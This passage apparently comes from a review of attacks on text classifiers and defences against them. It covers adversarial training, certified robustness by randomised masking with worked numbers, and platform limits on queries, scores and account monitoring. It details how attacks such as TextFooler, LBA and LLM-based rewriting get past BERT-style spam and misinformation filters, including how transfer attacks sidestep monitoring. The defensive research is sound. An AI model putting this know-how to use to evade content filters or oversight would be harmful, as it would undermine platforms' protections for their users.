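Training a classifier on one attack often protects it against similar attacks but does little against others. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on messages with inserted characters and compared it with a filter trained on all the attacks. The first filter was at most 2.3 points worse on five similar attacks but 19.8 points worse on messages with lookalike letters. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) trained a classifier on texts with an added sentence that names one of the possible labels. This lowered the success rate of unfamiliar sentences of the same kind by 30.0 points, but lowered the success rate of attacks using Unicode characters by only 2.2 points. Training on a different kind of attack made one unfamiliar attack 6.2 points more successful.

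Tamber and colleagues likewise found that training against one attack often failed to protect against others, while combining methods gave broader protection. Training only on synonym swaps is therefore unlikely to give much protection against paraphrases.

Another approach is to let the attacker improve during training. In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 fake articles in each of five rounds. After each round, the detector trained on the new fakes, and the language model received a critique that listed suspicious words and suggested changes. They report that the detector also did better on fakes by an attacker it had not trained against. However, the language model changes names, numbers or outcomes in real articles, so the correct label changes from real to fake. The detector learns to spot these invented facts with the help of a database of about 811,000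 news articles, and its results provide little evidence of how well it would detect false articles that someone has merely reworded.

### Certified robustness

A test can show only that particular attacks failed. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Bethany and colleagues cite two methods that provide this guarantee for text, SAFER (2020) and RanMASK (2023). Both use randomised smoothing, in which the classifier labels many randomly altered copies of a text and the most common label becomes the answer.

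The simplest version to calculate hides words at random:

1. Make many copies of the text, each of which keeps k randomly chosen words and masks the rest.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Count the votes and return the most common label.

Suppose an attacker replaces d of the text's N words. A copy in which all d of those words are masked looks exactly as it would have without the attack, so its vote can't change. The share of copies that show at least one replaced word is

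Δ = 1 − C(N − d, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two possible labels, the answer is safe if the correct label's share of the vote is above 50% + Δ.

For example, a defence might classify a 20-word spam message by majority vote over copies that each keep four of its words. If the attacker replaces one word, the replacement appears in 20% of the copies. If the classifier originally labelled 85% of the copies as spam, at least 65% will still get that label, and the majority can't change. With two replaced words, the share of copies containing at least one of them (Δ) rises to 36.8%. The spam vote could then fall to 48.2%, so the guarantee covers only one replacement.

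The developer has to estimate the vote by classifying a sample of perhaps hundreds or thousands of copies of each message, so the guarantee takes more computation and holds only with high probability. A classifier that gets only four words at a time will also make more mistakes on ordinary messages. Replacing one word can change the correct label, as when "imperfect" replaces "perfect", so a guarantee that covers every possible replacement forces the classifier to ignore some changes that matter. SAFER avoids this problem by randomly replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list, but its guarantee covers only replacements from that list.

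Neither guarantee extends to a rewritten sentence. When Gemma 2B rephrased the sentence about food prices in the TREPAT study, it kept only five of the eleven original words. Even if each copy kept only one word, that word would be one of the six changed words in 6/11, or 55%, of the copies, so a unanimous vote for the correct label could become a minority. Keeping more words per copy (a larger k) increases this share, Δ, so no choice of k helps. The calculation also assumes that every word keeps its place, but the rephrased sentence is one word shorter.

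A developer could instead hold the vote over paraphrases of the text, which might make attacks harder but would not provide the same kind of guarantee. That guarantee depends on knowing how many identical masked copies the original and altered texts share. Two differently worded sentences may share few paraphrases, and there is no simple formula for how many.

### Limiting queries, scores and accounts

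A platform can also make an attack harder without changing its classifier, by capping the number of submissions, hiding confidence scores, and watching for accounts that behave like attackers. How well these measures work depends on what each attack needs.

| Attack | Needs scores from the target | Queries to the target per text |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | yes | 166 on average for a 20-word review |
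| TREPAT | yes | up to 50 |
| LBA | no | 50 to 1,000 in its tests |
| Claim rewriting by Bethany and colleagues | no | up to 10 |
| Dynamic Deceptor | no | about 9 at most |
| StealthRL, once trained | no | none |

A cap on queries hinders attacks that test words one at a time, such as TextFooler, much more than it hinders language-model attacks. Bethany and colleagues' attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four rounds, so a limit of four submissions per claim would still leave a success rate of roughly 24% to 30% on Verifact. To enforce this limit, the platform would also have to recognise differently worded posts, perhaps from different accounts, as versions of the same claim.

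Hiding a classifier's scores stops TextFooler and TREPAT from working directly on it and makes it harder to train an attacker. But it doesn't protect against attacks that need only labels, such as LBA.

Account monitoring can detect attackers by their failed attempts. On Perplexity, the claim-rewriting attack failed on about 80 of every 100 claims after using all ten queries, so attacking 100 claims would produce at least 800 failed submissions. Many would be variations on the same claims, which a program could group by their embeddings. Monitoring would hinder any attack that learns by trial and error on the real system, especially one that trains an attacker model and needs hundreds of thousands of answers. Monitoring would be harder on a forum, where honest users also reword and resubmit blocked posts, and an attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts.

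Transfer attacks avoid all three limits because the attacker searches on a surrogate model and sends the platform only the finished text, as one post from one account. The platform could make transfer harder by using a classifier unlike those anyone can download, since word substitutions transferred best between similar models. This would probably help less against Dynamic Deceptor, whose rewrites also fooled classifiers very different from the ones it attacked.
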